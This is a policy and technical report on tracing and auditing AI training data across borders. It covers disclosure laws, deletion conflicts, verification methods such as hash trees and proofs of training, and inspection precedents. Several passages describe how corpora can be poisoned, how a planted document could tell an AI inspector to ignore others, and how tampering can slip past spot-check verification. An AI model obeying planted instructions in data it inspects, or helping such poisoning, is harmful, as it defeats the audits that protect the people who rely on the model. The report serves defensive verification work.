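Deduplication discards the web addresses of the copies it removes, so the only recorded source of an article may be a site that copied it. A developer could store those addresses with the copy it keeps. At 100 bytes each, the addresses of the roughly 29 billion documents that the Olmo 3 team removed at this stage would take up about 3 terabytes. Developers have little commercial reason to keep the addresses, because they don't improve the model.

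Filtering also breaks the link between a text and its source. When software cuts repeated passages from a document, the remaining text may not match any published page. If the developer keeps the filter's code but no log of what it cut, an inspector has to rerun the whole process to find out what is missing.

When data changes hands, one party can make the other's records unusable. *Proof-of-Retention* (MacMillan and Krishnan, 2026) gives the example of a marketing firm that buys user data from a broker and records which of the broker's entries each row came from, so that an auditor can later check that the users consented. The broker then moves to a new database, deletes some users and gives others new identification numbers. The firm still has its notes, but the references in them no longer work. A developer that licenses an archive faces the same risk, however good its own record-keeping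 is.

### What audits of public datasets found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, has carried out the best-known audits. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators, sources and licences, and compared the results with the labels on popular hosting sites. More than 70% of the labels omitted the licence, and more than half of the licences given were wrong.

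The group's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training collections. In one year, site owners used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. A record of permission therefore needs a date, because a page that a crawler copied lawfully in early 2023 might have been closed to it a year later.

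*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets from 67 countries. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences. But when the researchers traced the widely used datasets back to their source material, they found that over 80% of the content carried a ban on commercial use. Dataset creators had repackaged restricted material under looser terms, or under none. A dataset's licence is therefore weak evidence to a developer of the restrictions on its contents. The group's 2025 study of models on the hosting site Hugging Face found that openness about training data was declining.

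All of this concerns public datasets, which outsiders can examine. Nobody has done a comparable audit of the private archives that frontier developers buy. Those archives may have better records, because they are sold under contract, but buyers have no easy way to check.

### What the law requires

#### The EU's public summary

The AI Act's public summary must appear no later than the day the model goes on the EU market. The required detail differs by source, as set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For the invented corpus it would work roughly as follows:

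- Web pages. Suppose that 5 billion of the 8 billion came from Common Crawl and 3 billion from the developer's own crawler, which visited 30 million domains. The developer must name Common Crawl and give a link. For its own crawler it must give the name, the behaviour, the period of collection and the top 10% of domains by amount of content, which is 3 million names. Small companies may list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
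- Licensed or bought archives. If the developer signed a licence with the rightsholders, it need only state that it did so and whether the material was text, images, audio or video. It must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.
- User documents. The developer describes the products that it collected them from.
- Model outputs. It names the models that generated them, if those models are on the market. Using a model to clean or enrich existing data doesn't count.
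- Contractors' work. A short description is enough.

The domain list is the most useful part for tracing a document, but it is easy to avoid because it covers only pages crawled by the developer or somebody acting for it. A developer that relies on Common Crawl only has to name it and link to it. Smaller public datasets can also go unnamed, because the template requires names only for those that exceed 3% of all the public data of the same type. If a developer used 5 billion public documents of similar length, a dataset of 149 million could go unnamed.

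The Commission recommends but does not require that developers answer requests from rightsholders about domains not on the list. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data.

#### The documentation for the AI Office

Annex XI of the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. It must cover the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained and selected it, the number of data points, how the data was cleaned and filtered, and how unsuitable sources are detected. Because this documentation is confidential, developers can be more candid in it than in the public summary. But it describes the corpus as a whole, so a developer could satisfy the wording of the annex without recording where any individual document came from. Free and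 open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from this documentation, but not from the public summary.

#### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, how they were cleaned, when the data were collected and when the developer first used them. The EU template does not include the date of first use, which would help someone work out which model was trained on which data.

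California's disclosure law also applies to foreign developers, and it covers systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an illustrator might get a dataset's name and collection period to investigate, but not a searchable list of works. xAI is challenging the law. A federal judge refused to temporarily block its enforcement, xAI argued its appeal on 18 November 2026, and the court had not ruled by 28 November.

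#### China's training data standards

China's standards include a numerical test of the data itself, which the Western laws lack. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, requires developers to sample each source before collecting from it and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They must test again after collection.

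Developers must also keep documents for each type of source: the licence for an open dataset, a valid contract for purchased data, a record of authorisation for user data, and a record of collection for data they gathered themselves. If they use foreign data, they must combine it with a reasonable amount of domestic data.

The finished corpus must then pass two tests. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of the items it checks must pass. For the hypothetical corpus, the software would have to check a billion documents, and the corpus could still pass this test with up to 20 million bad ones among them. At a minute per document, one person could finish the manual check in two working weeks.

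A document fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright, so the test is mainly about content. GB/T 45654, a national standard that builds on the 2024 requirements, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but officials rely on these requirements when companies register a chatbot before its public launch, so ignoring them is risky for a developer.

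#### The EDPB's scraping guidelines

Data protection law would require the fullest list of sources. Under the EDPB's draft of July 2026, the notice that a developer publishes when it cannot contact people individually must give a "precise indication" of its sources. If a complete list is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the developer must list as many sources as it can, describe the types it left out and explain why.

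The EDPB's draft also recommends, as good practice, publishing the domain names and addresses of scraped pages in a searchable format, with the date or period of collection. It says developers should timestamp data when they scrape it and check random samples for accuracy. A developer that uses another organisation's scraped dataset should link to that organisation and explain how it collected the data. The law firm Sidley suggests in *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* that dataset buyers look into their suppliers' practices before relying on them.

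If developers followed the draft recommendations, anyone could check whether a page was in the crawl. But developers have reason not to, because a list of 8 billion addresses would reveal much of what a competitor wants to know, and the recommendations are not binding even in final form. They also apply only where the GDPR does, so a developer that thinks its crawl falls outside the regulation would ignore the recommendations entirely.

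#### The requirements compared

| Field | EU public summary | AI Office documentation | AB 2013 | China's 2024 requirements | EDPB draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Large public datasets; top 10% of domains from own crawl | Type and provenance | Sources or owners of datasets | Records for each source | As complete a list as possible; addresses recommended |
| Time | Months when the crawl began and ended | No specific field | Collection period and first use | No specific field | Date or period recommended |
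| Licence | Whether rightsholders licensed data | No specific field | Whether bought or licensed | Licence, contract or authorisation on file | Not covered |
| Changes | Steps against illegal content | Cleaning and filtering methods | Whether cleaned, and why | Filtering and sample tests | Filtering of personal data |
| Country | Regional features, if readily available | No specific field | No specific field | Mix of foreign and domestic data | No specific field |
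| Reader | Anyone | AI Office on request | Anyone | Chinese officials | Anyone |

None of the five requires a fingerprint, so an inspector with every document on this list still could not prove that a given text was the one the developer collected.

### What developers have published

The summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little a developer can disclose while filling in every box. OpenAI names one dataset, Common Crawl, but not the version, although Common Crawl publishes a new one every few weeks or months. The stated crawl period spans 13 years, so someone who took down a blog in 2019 cannot tell from it whether the blog was collected. Where the template requires a list of domains, OpenAI describes categories, such as patent repositories and region-specific portals. On licences with rightsholders, it adds a third box, "Other", instead of ticking yes or no, and explains that it enters into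 "broad partnerships". It ends the description of its private datasets with an assurance that it complied with the law.

Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 has similar gaps. According to *Claude Opus 5*, a set of evaluation notes from the AI Accountability Lab, the summary describes the company's crawler adequately but names no dataset except Common Crawl, and it does not list the services that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data. Anthropic's separate privacy notice, written for people whose data the company may hold, also describes sources by category, referring to web pages that are freely available to anyone rather than giving a searchable list of addresses.

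The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published the week the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The researchers could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, the lab's tracker also listed ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, and the lab noted that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

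Small, open developers do much better. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored five early summaries against 242 criteria, with one person grading and another checking. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as its official summary.

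However, the scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, and even a perfectly completed template would not let a reader trace any one document. Bria AI, which trains image models only on licensed material, scored 95% for usefulness. The template requires very little about licensed data, so Bria could score well without naming any supplier.

The first Californian disclosures were no more specific. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions that closely followed the statute's "high-level summary" wording.

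A case at the EU's Court of Justice shows how the missing detail can weaken a publisher's claim. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles, and the Budapest court asked the EU court about both training and the chatbot's answers. The advocate general, who advises the judges but does not bind them, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He accepts that the chatbot presumably used them when it answered users. The publisher has some evidence of that use in the chatbot's answers, but only Google's records could settle what went into training. A list of domains might have supplied the missing evidence if Google's own crawler had collected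 the articles and the publisher's site was large enough to make the top 10%.

### Deleting data and keeping the evidence

Data protection law makes auditing harder because it requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Under the EDPB's draft, a developer that relies on the allowance for sensitive data collected by accident, such as health records, must delete the data immediately after collection or as soon as the developer finds it, and must act on a plausible request from the person concerned. The GDPR also does not require developers to keep identifying details just to answer people's requests later.

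Suppose the Californian developer trains its model in January and deletes 2 million documents over the following year, some at users' request and some because a filter found medical details. If the developer lodged only a single hash of the whole corpus before training, that hash will no longer match when an auditor checks it the next January. The auditor cannot tell from the mismatch whether the developer removed patients' records or documents that would have embarrassed it.

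The EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Deleting the source documents can therefore remove the evidence of what the model learned without removing the documents' effect on the model, which makes it harder to audit.

A similar conflict arose in May 2025, when an American judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty ended that September. The order concerned the model's outputs, not its training data, but it also set the newspaper's need for evidence against users' requests to erase their data.

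There are several ways to ease the conflict, none complete:

- Keep a deletion log. The developer erases the text but keeps its fingerprint, the date and the reason. If it had lodged a fingerprint for each document and not just one for the whole corpus, an auditor could confirm that the remaining documents were unchanged and count the missing ones. A log is cheap. But the fingerprint may itself be personal data, since anyone who has the original text can use it to confirm that the text was in the corpus, and an auditor who suspects that a deleted document was poisoned can't read it.
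- Keep the addresses and collect the pages again. This fails often, because pages change and vanish. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer available. A new copy is also useless for poisoning if the attacker has since restored the original page.
- Inspect before deleting. An auditor who examines the corpus before training sees nearly everything, and the developer can then delete on schedule. This requires auditors to arrive far earlier than any of the present rules provide for.
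- Keep a sealed copy with an independent custodian for a fixed period. This preserves the most evidence and has the weakest legal footing. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request for erasure when EU or national law obliges it to process the data. The AI Act obliges developers to keep documentation about the corpus but not the corpus itself, so there is no such duty to rely on. Legislators could create one. A Californian or Chinese retention law would not count, because the exception is limited to the law of the EU and its members.

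MacMillan and Krishnan propose a way for an auditor to check that a company has kept the data it promised to keep, without seeing the data. When two companies exchange data, a trusted broker prepares a set of challenges by hashing the data together with random numbers. The auditor later reveals one of the numbers, and only a company that still has the data can compute the right hash. The design is for tables rather than web text, and the researchers have not built or tested it. A company that honoured an erasure request would fail the next challenge, so the contract would have to allow for such requests and the broker would have to update the challenges.

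Deletion logs should be standard practice because they cost little and expose few people's data. The law should require a sealed copy of the corpus only for frontier models, and perhaps only of a random sample. In the hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, a 0.1% sample would be 10 million documents, and storing it would retain far fewer people's data than storing the full corpus.

### What each cross-border regime records

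Data flow rules add little to these records, mostly because they track transfers of data rather than individual documents. Localisation laws add the most, but only for the small part of the corpus whose originals they keep in one place.

The table rates each regime on provenance alone. It uses the earlier sections' assumptions that 455 million documents count as exported from the EU and that 90 million user documents come from countries that prohibit their export.

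| Regime | Records it creates | Part of the invented corpus | Who can read them | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU adequacy decisions | None for individual shipments | Up to 455 million exported documents | Nobody | No help |
| Standard contractual clauses | Types of data and people, purpose, storage period | Up to 455 million exported documents | The parties; European authorities on request | Useful for tracing a supplier, not a document |
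| Binding corporate rules | Internal audits of the group's data handling | 200 million chats from Ireland | The group; European authorities on request | Weak |
| Chinese export screening | Scale and sensitivity, purpose, storage sites, onward recipients | Only data collected in China and sent abroad | Chinese officials | Good on destination, poor on origin |
| Data localisation laws | The original data, kept in the country | 90 million user documents | Local authorities | Best for those documents, if outsiders can get in |
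| US rule on bulk sensitive data | Types, volumes, recipients, use and method of transfer, kept for 10 years | Sensitive data in the user and licensed documents, if a covered person gets access | The company and its auditor; the Justice Department on demand | Good on destination, silent on origin |
| Global CBPR certification | Records of processing, from April 2027 | Only what the developer certifies, perhaps the 600 million user documents | The certifier and privacy authorities | Depends on how much the company records |
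| DFFT and the OECD declaration | None | None | Nobody | No help |
| Trade agreements | None | Potentially all of it | Nobody | May obstruct demands for the filters' code |

No row reliably covers the 8 billion crawled pages. If the developer stored them with a separate cloud company outside Europe, the standard clauses could cover the personal data in them, but the annex would name the developer as the exporter and would not identify the websites the pages came from.

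## Inspecting a dataset that may not leave the country

When a law keeps a corpus inside a country, a foreign inspector cannot ask for a copy or log in from abroad. Either the inspector travels to the data, or somebody runs a check where the data is stored and sends only the result abroad. Computer scientists have mostly worked on the second option, using models far smaller than today's frontier models. Governments have more experience of sending inspectors, though in accounting rather than AI.

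### Hash commitments

The simplest check shows that a dataset has not changed since a certain date. A hash tree combines the fingerprints of many documents into one. Suppose a corpus has four documents, A to D, and fingerprints are two characters long (real ones usually have 64).

1. The developer hashes each document and gets 3f for A, a1 for B, 77 for C and c4 for D.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair: 3f with a1 gives 9b, and 77 with c4 gives 2e.
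3. It hashes 9b with 2e and gets d0, called the root.
4. Before training starts, it publishes d0 or lodges it with a regulator.

A year later, an inspector wants to know whether document C is one of the originals. The developer hands over C and the fingerprints c4 and 9b, so the inspector does not have to read A, B or D. The inspector hashes C to get 77, hashes 77 with c4 to get 2e, and hashes 9b with 2e to get d0, which matches. If the developer had altered C, the last hash would not be d0.

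For the hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, the tree would have 34 levels, so checking one document would take 34 fingerprints, or about a kilobyte of data. A processor core that hashes a gigabyte per second would process the corpus's 38 terabytes in under 11 hours. The amount of work doesn't depend on the size of the model, so developers could do this for frontier models today.

The root of the hash tree is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about anybody, so export rules give little reason to block its transfer. A Chinese developer that published its root before any foreign authority asked for it would probably also avoid the ban on giving foreign authorities data stored in China. The fingerprints of single documents are more sensitive, since they can confirm that a known text was in the corpus. To prevent this, the developer can add a secret random number to each document before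 hashing it. If the developer later erases a document and its number, nobody can match the remaining fingerprint to a text, and the rest of the tree can still be verified.

A commitment does not show that the corpus is complete or harmless, or that any model trained on it.

### Testing whether the data produced the weights

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to close that gap. They coined the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince an inspector that particular data produced particular weights. Their own version works like this:

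1. The developer computes a random seed from the fingerprints of all the documents. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. Changing one letter in the corpus would reshuffle everything, which makes it very hard to invent a different corpus afterwards that fits the finished weights.
2. During training, the developer saves regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
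3. The inspector receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and measures how well each checkpoint predicts the documents the model had supposedly just seen. Models briefly overfit to recent documents, predicting them better than similar text they have never seen. Checkpoints that the developer made up lack this pattern.
4. If a stretch of training looks odd, for example because the weights moved unusually far, the inspector retrains that stretch and compares the results.

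With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. The researchers trained a model with 124 million weights and also analysed published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights.

The tests are good at catching large lies. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added data from the code-sharing site GitHub to one stretch of training, equal to 5% of that stretch. The memorisation test missed it, but a jump in the weights revealed it and retraining confirmed it. The researchers accept that an attacker who adds a modest amount of data to a few stretches would escape detection, and that the method cannot yet spot backdoors. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now rely on heavily. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, and the data from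 those attempts does not exist when the developer computes the seed. The inspector also has to see the data, the weights and the code, so the method does not by itself help with data that may not leave the country.

Two projects from 2026 aim to catch smaller lies. The company Gensyn built *OPEN-1B* so that its training gives exactly the same result on any common hardware. Ordinary chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round differently, so even an honest rerun ends with slightly different weights, and that difference can hide cheating. Gensyn fixed the order of every sum and published a hash for every step. Anyone can replay one of the roughly 81,000 steps on a single machine and check that the hashes match. If volunteers replay all of them, they would detect any undisclosed data. Making training exactly reproducible made it about five times as expensive as with ordinary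 software, for a model with 1.61 billion weights. The project also depends on publishing the whole corpus, though a local inspector could replay steps of training on a secret corpus.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system with lower overhead that keeps the data private. A program runs beside the training code and writes a signed log with a fingerprint of the documents and the weights at each step. It also replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the log is accurate. An inspector abroad can check the log without receiving the documents. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to the training time.

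Liu and Sharma caught nearly all the tampering that they spread evenly through a training run at levels known to poison a model. Detection is less likely if a developer concentrates the tampering in fewer steps. If it slips undeclared documents into 300 steps, spot checks that replay 1% of the run's steps have about a 5% chance of missing them all. If it uses only ten steps, the chance is about 90%. Replaying more steps makes detection more likely but takes more computing. The system also relies on a deliberately obscured program on the developer's own computer, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge. That assumption is reasonable for the system's intended users, researchers competing on a public leaderboard, but it would be generous for a company with a government's help.

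### Hardware that signs for its work

Some processors can produce evidence of what they have run, using a secret signing key that the manufacturer puts in each chip. The chip hashes the program it is about to run, blocks the machine's owner from accessing the program's memory, and signs a statement about what it ran. Nvidia has included a version of this feature in its data-centre chips since the H100 generation.

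A developer in Hangzhou could load its corpus onto such machines, which would hash each document, compare the result with the published root, train the model and sign a statement linking the root to a fingerprint of the weights. A regulator in Berlin would receive the statement but none of the documents. The statement would show that a particular program had processed particular files, but not that the files were harmless. Because the chips train at close to normal speed, the method should scale to large models better than most alternatives. No frontier developer appears to have published a training run attested in this way.

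The statement is worthless if someone steals the key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centre. The chipmaker's nationality is also a problem. A Chinese regulator relying on Nvidia chips would be trusting a key made by a company under American law, and American inspectors would have the same doubt about Huawei chips.

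*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to reduce how much an inspector must trust the developer's machines. The inspector holds only hashes of the data and the checkpoints. The developer copies the files to a separate cluster that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes and runs the inspector's tests, such as those of Choi and colleagues. The inspector learns the result but never receives the files. This suits data localisation laws well because the cluster can be in the country where the data is. Both governments would still have to agree on who builds it, and each would worry that the other had tampered with the parts.

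An AI model could also inspect the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using AI systems that analyze sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive conclusion. In mid-2025, it estimated that this was one to four years away and warned that the models would have to become better at resisting manipulation. Manipulation is a risk with a training corpus because anyone who can plant a document in it could also plant one that tells the AI inspector to ignore the first.

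### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a committed corpus and a declared procedure produced a committed set of weights, without showing anybody a document. The inspector would need to trust only the mathematics, not a chip or a visiting colleague. But the proof would take a lot of computation, because the developer has to turn each calculation in the training run into equations that the inspector's computer can check.

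*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million weights. A newer system, zkDL, takes less than a second per step at that size, according to Liu and Sharma. If proving took one second per step for every 10 million weights, and the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving OPEN-1B's whole training run would take about five months. Frontier models are far larger, so today's systems cannot prove their training. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in a 2026 paper that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but no one has demonstrated it yet.

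Some work addresses much larger models, but it doesn't prove anything about training data. Liang and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, a figure that adds up separate benchmarks of the main operations. They prove that a finished model achieves a certain score on questions the auditor chose after the developer had committed to the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework meant to handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, but it proves only that a particular answer came from a particular model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that fine-tuning, the adjustment of an existing model, is the natural place to begin proving training itself, because developers can often train a small add-on while the main weights stay fixed, which leaves much less to prove.

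The ZkAudit system comes closer to what a foreign regulator would want. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the developer makes a cryptographic commitment to its dataset and weights and proves that it trained the weights on that dataset. Auditors can later ask the developer to compute something about the data or weights and prove that the answer is correct. The Berlin authority could ask how many of a Hangzhou developer's documents contain a German health insurance number, and receive the count instead of the documents. Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit as taking five and a half minutes per step for a model with 3.5 million weights.

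According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a zero-knowledge proof of training does not hide the training procedure, because the inspector needs it to check the proof. Developers often treat that procedure as a trade secret.

All the methods can show that a developer used the documents it declared, but none would detect a poisoned document that the developer declared in good faith.

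| Method | What it shows | What can still go wrong | Extra cost | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree | Documents are unchanged since the commitment | The model trained on something else | Hours of hashing | Any size |
| Tests by Choi and colleagues | The declared data probably produced the weights | Small additions escape | 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining | 1 billion weights |
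| Exact replay, as in *OPEN-1B* | Each replayed step used the declared data | Nobody replays some steps | About 5 times the normal cost | 1.61 billion |
| Signed log by Liu and Sharma | Undeclared data is unlikely | Tampering in a few steps, or a forged log | Up to 19% more time | 2.02 billion |
| Attested hardware | A given program processed given files | Someone steals the chip's key | Usually a modest slowdown | No known frontier run |
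| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The committed data produced the weights | Developers cannot afford it | Seconds to minutes per step, even for tiny models | About 10 million |

### American audit inspectors in China

None of these methods gives an inspector on-site access. The best precedent for obtaining it is a dispute over company accounts. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are. China and Hong Kong refused it access for years, citing national security and confidentiality. They were the only two places to do so, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

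Congress responded in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American exchanges to remove a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. Hundreds of Chinese companies faced possible delisting. Five state-owned ones began to leave voluntarily in August 2022, shortly before the two governments reached an agreement (Jones Day, *US and Chinese regulators sign agreement on access to audit materials*, 2022).

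According to a fact sheet from the PCAOB, the agreement had to meet three conditions:

- The board alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete audit papers, with nothing blacked out, and may keep what they need.
- They can interview anyone who worked on the audits.

CFO Brew's *The US and China say they’ve reached agreement on audits* (2022) reports that the two governments seemed to describe the deal differently in public. PCAOB chair Erica Williams said at the signing that the real test would come in practice, and sent inspectors within weeks. In December 2022 the board announced that it had received complete access. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that Williams credited the delisting law.

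Seven of the first eight audits that the inspectors reviewed in mainland China and Hong Kong had what the board called unacceptable rates of deficiencies, according to Nicodemus, Compliance Week's editor. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm and fined it $75,000 over its audits of the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies.

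The arrangement was still working in October 2026, when the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington was then scrutinising the agreement more closely. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side insists that it will not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depends on continued full access.

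So China will let a rival's inspectors in when the consequences of refusing are serious enough, even though it still bans unapproved disclosure to foreign authorities. Copying the arrangement for AI would be harder for two reasons.

Training data is more sensitive than audit papers. In 2022 China's securities regulator defended the audit deal by saying that audit papers generally contain no state secrets, private information or "vast user data". A training corpus with 600 million user documents contains such material, so the regulator's argument would count against an AI agreement.

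The threat is also weaker. Chinese companies badly wanted American investors' money, and delisting would have cut them off from it. Losing the European market would hurt a Chinese AI developer less, particularly if it publishes its weights and earns most of its income at home.

One feature of the audit agreement would make an AI version easier, however. American inspectors review the work of the accountants who audited a Chinese company, rather than the company's books. A Chinese firm could likewise inspect the Hangzhou corpus, and foreign inspectors could then check that firm's working papers: the samples it drew, the searches it ran, the hashes it compared and its reasons for passing doubtful documents. They would see only a little of the raw data. As with the audits, the inspectors themselves would have to choose which pieces of work to review.

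### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two frontier AI developers in the United States have invited outside inspectors in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test models or study their inner workings. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

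It is unclear whether either arrangement covers training data. Employee-like access might include a corpus, since some employees can open it, but searching 10 billion documents also takes time, tools and a mandate. OpenAI's assessors could look at training data only if their agreed scope included it.

An AI developer can end its assessors' contract or let it lapse, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. In that respect the PCAOB is the better comparison, because its inspectors enter under a law backed by a penalty. Embedded assessors are still useful for data that cannot travel, because they work where the corpus is and a foreign regulator can read their published findings without any personal data crossing a border. A sensible next step would be for both companies to add training data to the assessors' remit, starting with a check of the corpus against a root lodged before training.

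### Building the checks into transfer rules

Existing transfer rules could carry some of these checks in three ways.

A French publisher that uses standard contractual clauses could add terms requiring a Californian developer to accept and keep a hash tree of the archive and a log of where each article came from. The developer would also have to record every document it later removed and show a European authority, on request, that the articles in its corpus match the tree.

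The nearest proposal in the literature is MacMillan and Krishnan's design for sales of data tables, which treats each sale as a contract to preserve evidence. Each side must keep enough to reproduce what was sold but may choose how to store it, which would suit suppliers in many countries with different systems. To check the data before export, the trusted broker in their design would have to be in the supplier's country.

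The clause would cost little, but few publishers could insist on it, so the Commission would have to make it standard. It has an obvious opportunity to do so in the separate clauses it has promised for importers already bound by the GDPR. Even then, the clause would rarely cover crawled pages, and a matching hash would show only that nobody had altered an article since the publisher hashed it.

The European Commission could decide that Japan, for instance, inspects training data to an equivalent standard, and then accept a Japanese report on a corpus in Osaka. This could be modelled on product law. The AI Act already allows the EU to authorise assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, but only for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

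Such a finding should differ from a data adequacy decision by requiring a test of access. The Commission approves a country's data protection mainly by studying its laws and practice, whereas the PCAOB sent inspectors to test whether it had complete access before declaring that it did. The Commission could likewise ask for a trial inspection of one corpus and observe it.

Recognizing another country's inspections would work between allies but fail between rivals, where it matters most. The EU is very unlikely to find Chinese inspections equivalent, because the Chinese state could itself be planting documents. China has the same reason to doubt American inspections. Rivals would more plausibly agree to joint inspections, in which each side brings its own software to a sealed cluster so that neither has to rely on the other's word.

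Certification could let one inspection serve many countries. In *ZKPROV* (2025), a designated authority certifies a dataset, and the developer attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each of its model's answers, showing that the model was trained on certified data. Users abroad can check the proof without seeing the dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls proofs of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data, and that warning applies here too. If the authority certified the documents without opening them, the proof would still be mathematically valid, but users would learn nothing from it about the documents' contents.

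*A Blockchain-Enabled Approach to Cross-Border Compliance and Trust* (Kulothungan, 2025) proposes an international network of accredited AI auditors who record their findings on a shared, tamper-proof ledger, beginning with the financial sector. The proposal is a sketch with no working system. The ledger would preserve auditors' mistakes as well as their correct findings, so the accreditation matters much more than the blockchain. The Global CBPR Forum already accredits private certifiers across several countries, and could add a training data module with stricter rules than its current checks of written policies.

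Companies will object that all of this puts their secrets at risk, especially where the inspector's government owns or favours a competitor. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using third-party verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy. That works within one legal system, but a Californian developer could hardly sue an official in Beijing for a leak. A sealed cluster gives better protection because the inspector leaves with only a result.

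The burden on developers is a stronger objection to some methods than to others. A fivefold increase in training costs would be absurd for a frontier model, and developers would fiercely resist even a 19% delay. Building a hash tree takes less than a day of computing. It is also the only measure that a regulator cannot add later, because a root lodged after training cannot show what the corpus contained before. If developers lodge roots now and keep their corpora, inspectors can apply better tests to the same data once those tests exist.

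## Data poisoning: what a defence needs and what the rules supply

A proof that a developer trained its model on exactly the documents it declared would not show whether any of them were poisoned. A defender has to recognise a few poisoned documents among billions of harmless ones. The number an attacker needs depends on what they want the model to do, and researchers have only begun to measure it.

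### How many documents an attacker needs

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could get their own material into the largest public datasets. Some of these datasets were only lists of web addresses, so anyone who took over an abandoned site could change what people later downloaded from it. Others included copies of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Publishing a hash with each address partly fixes the first weakness, because a changed page no longer matches its hash.

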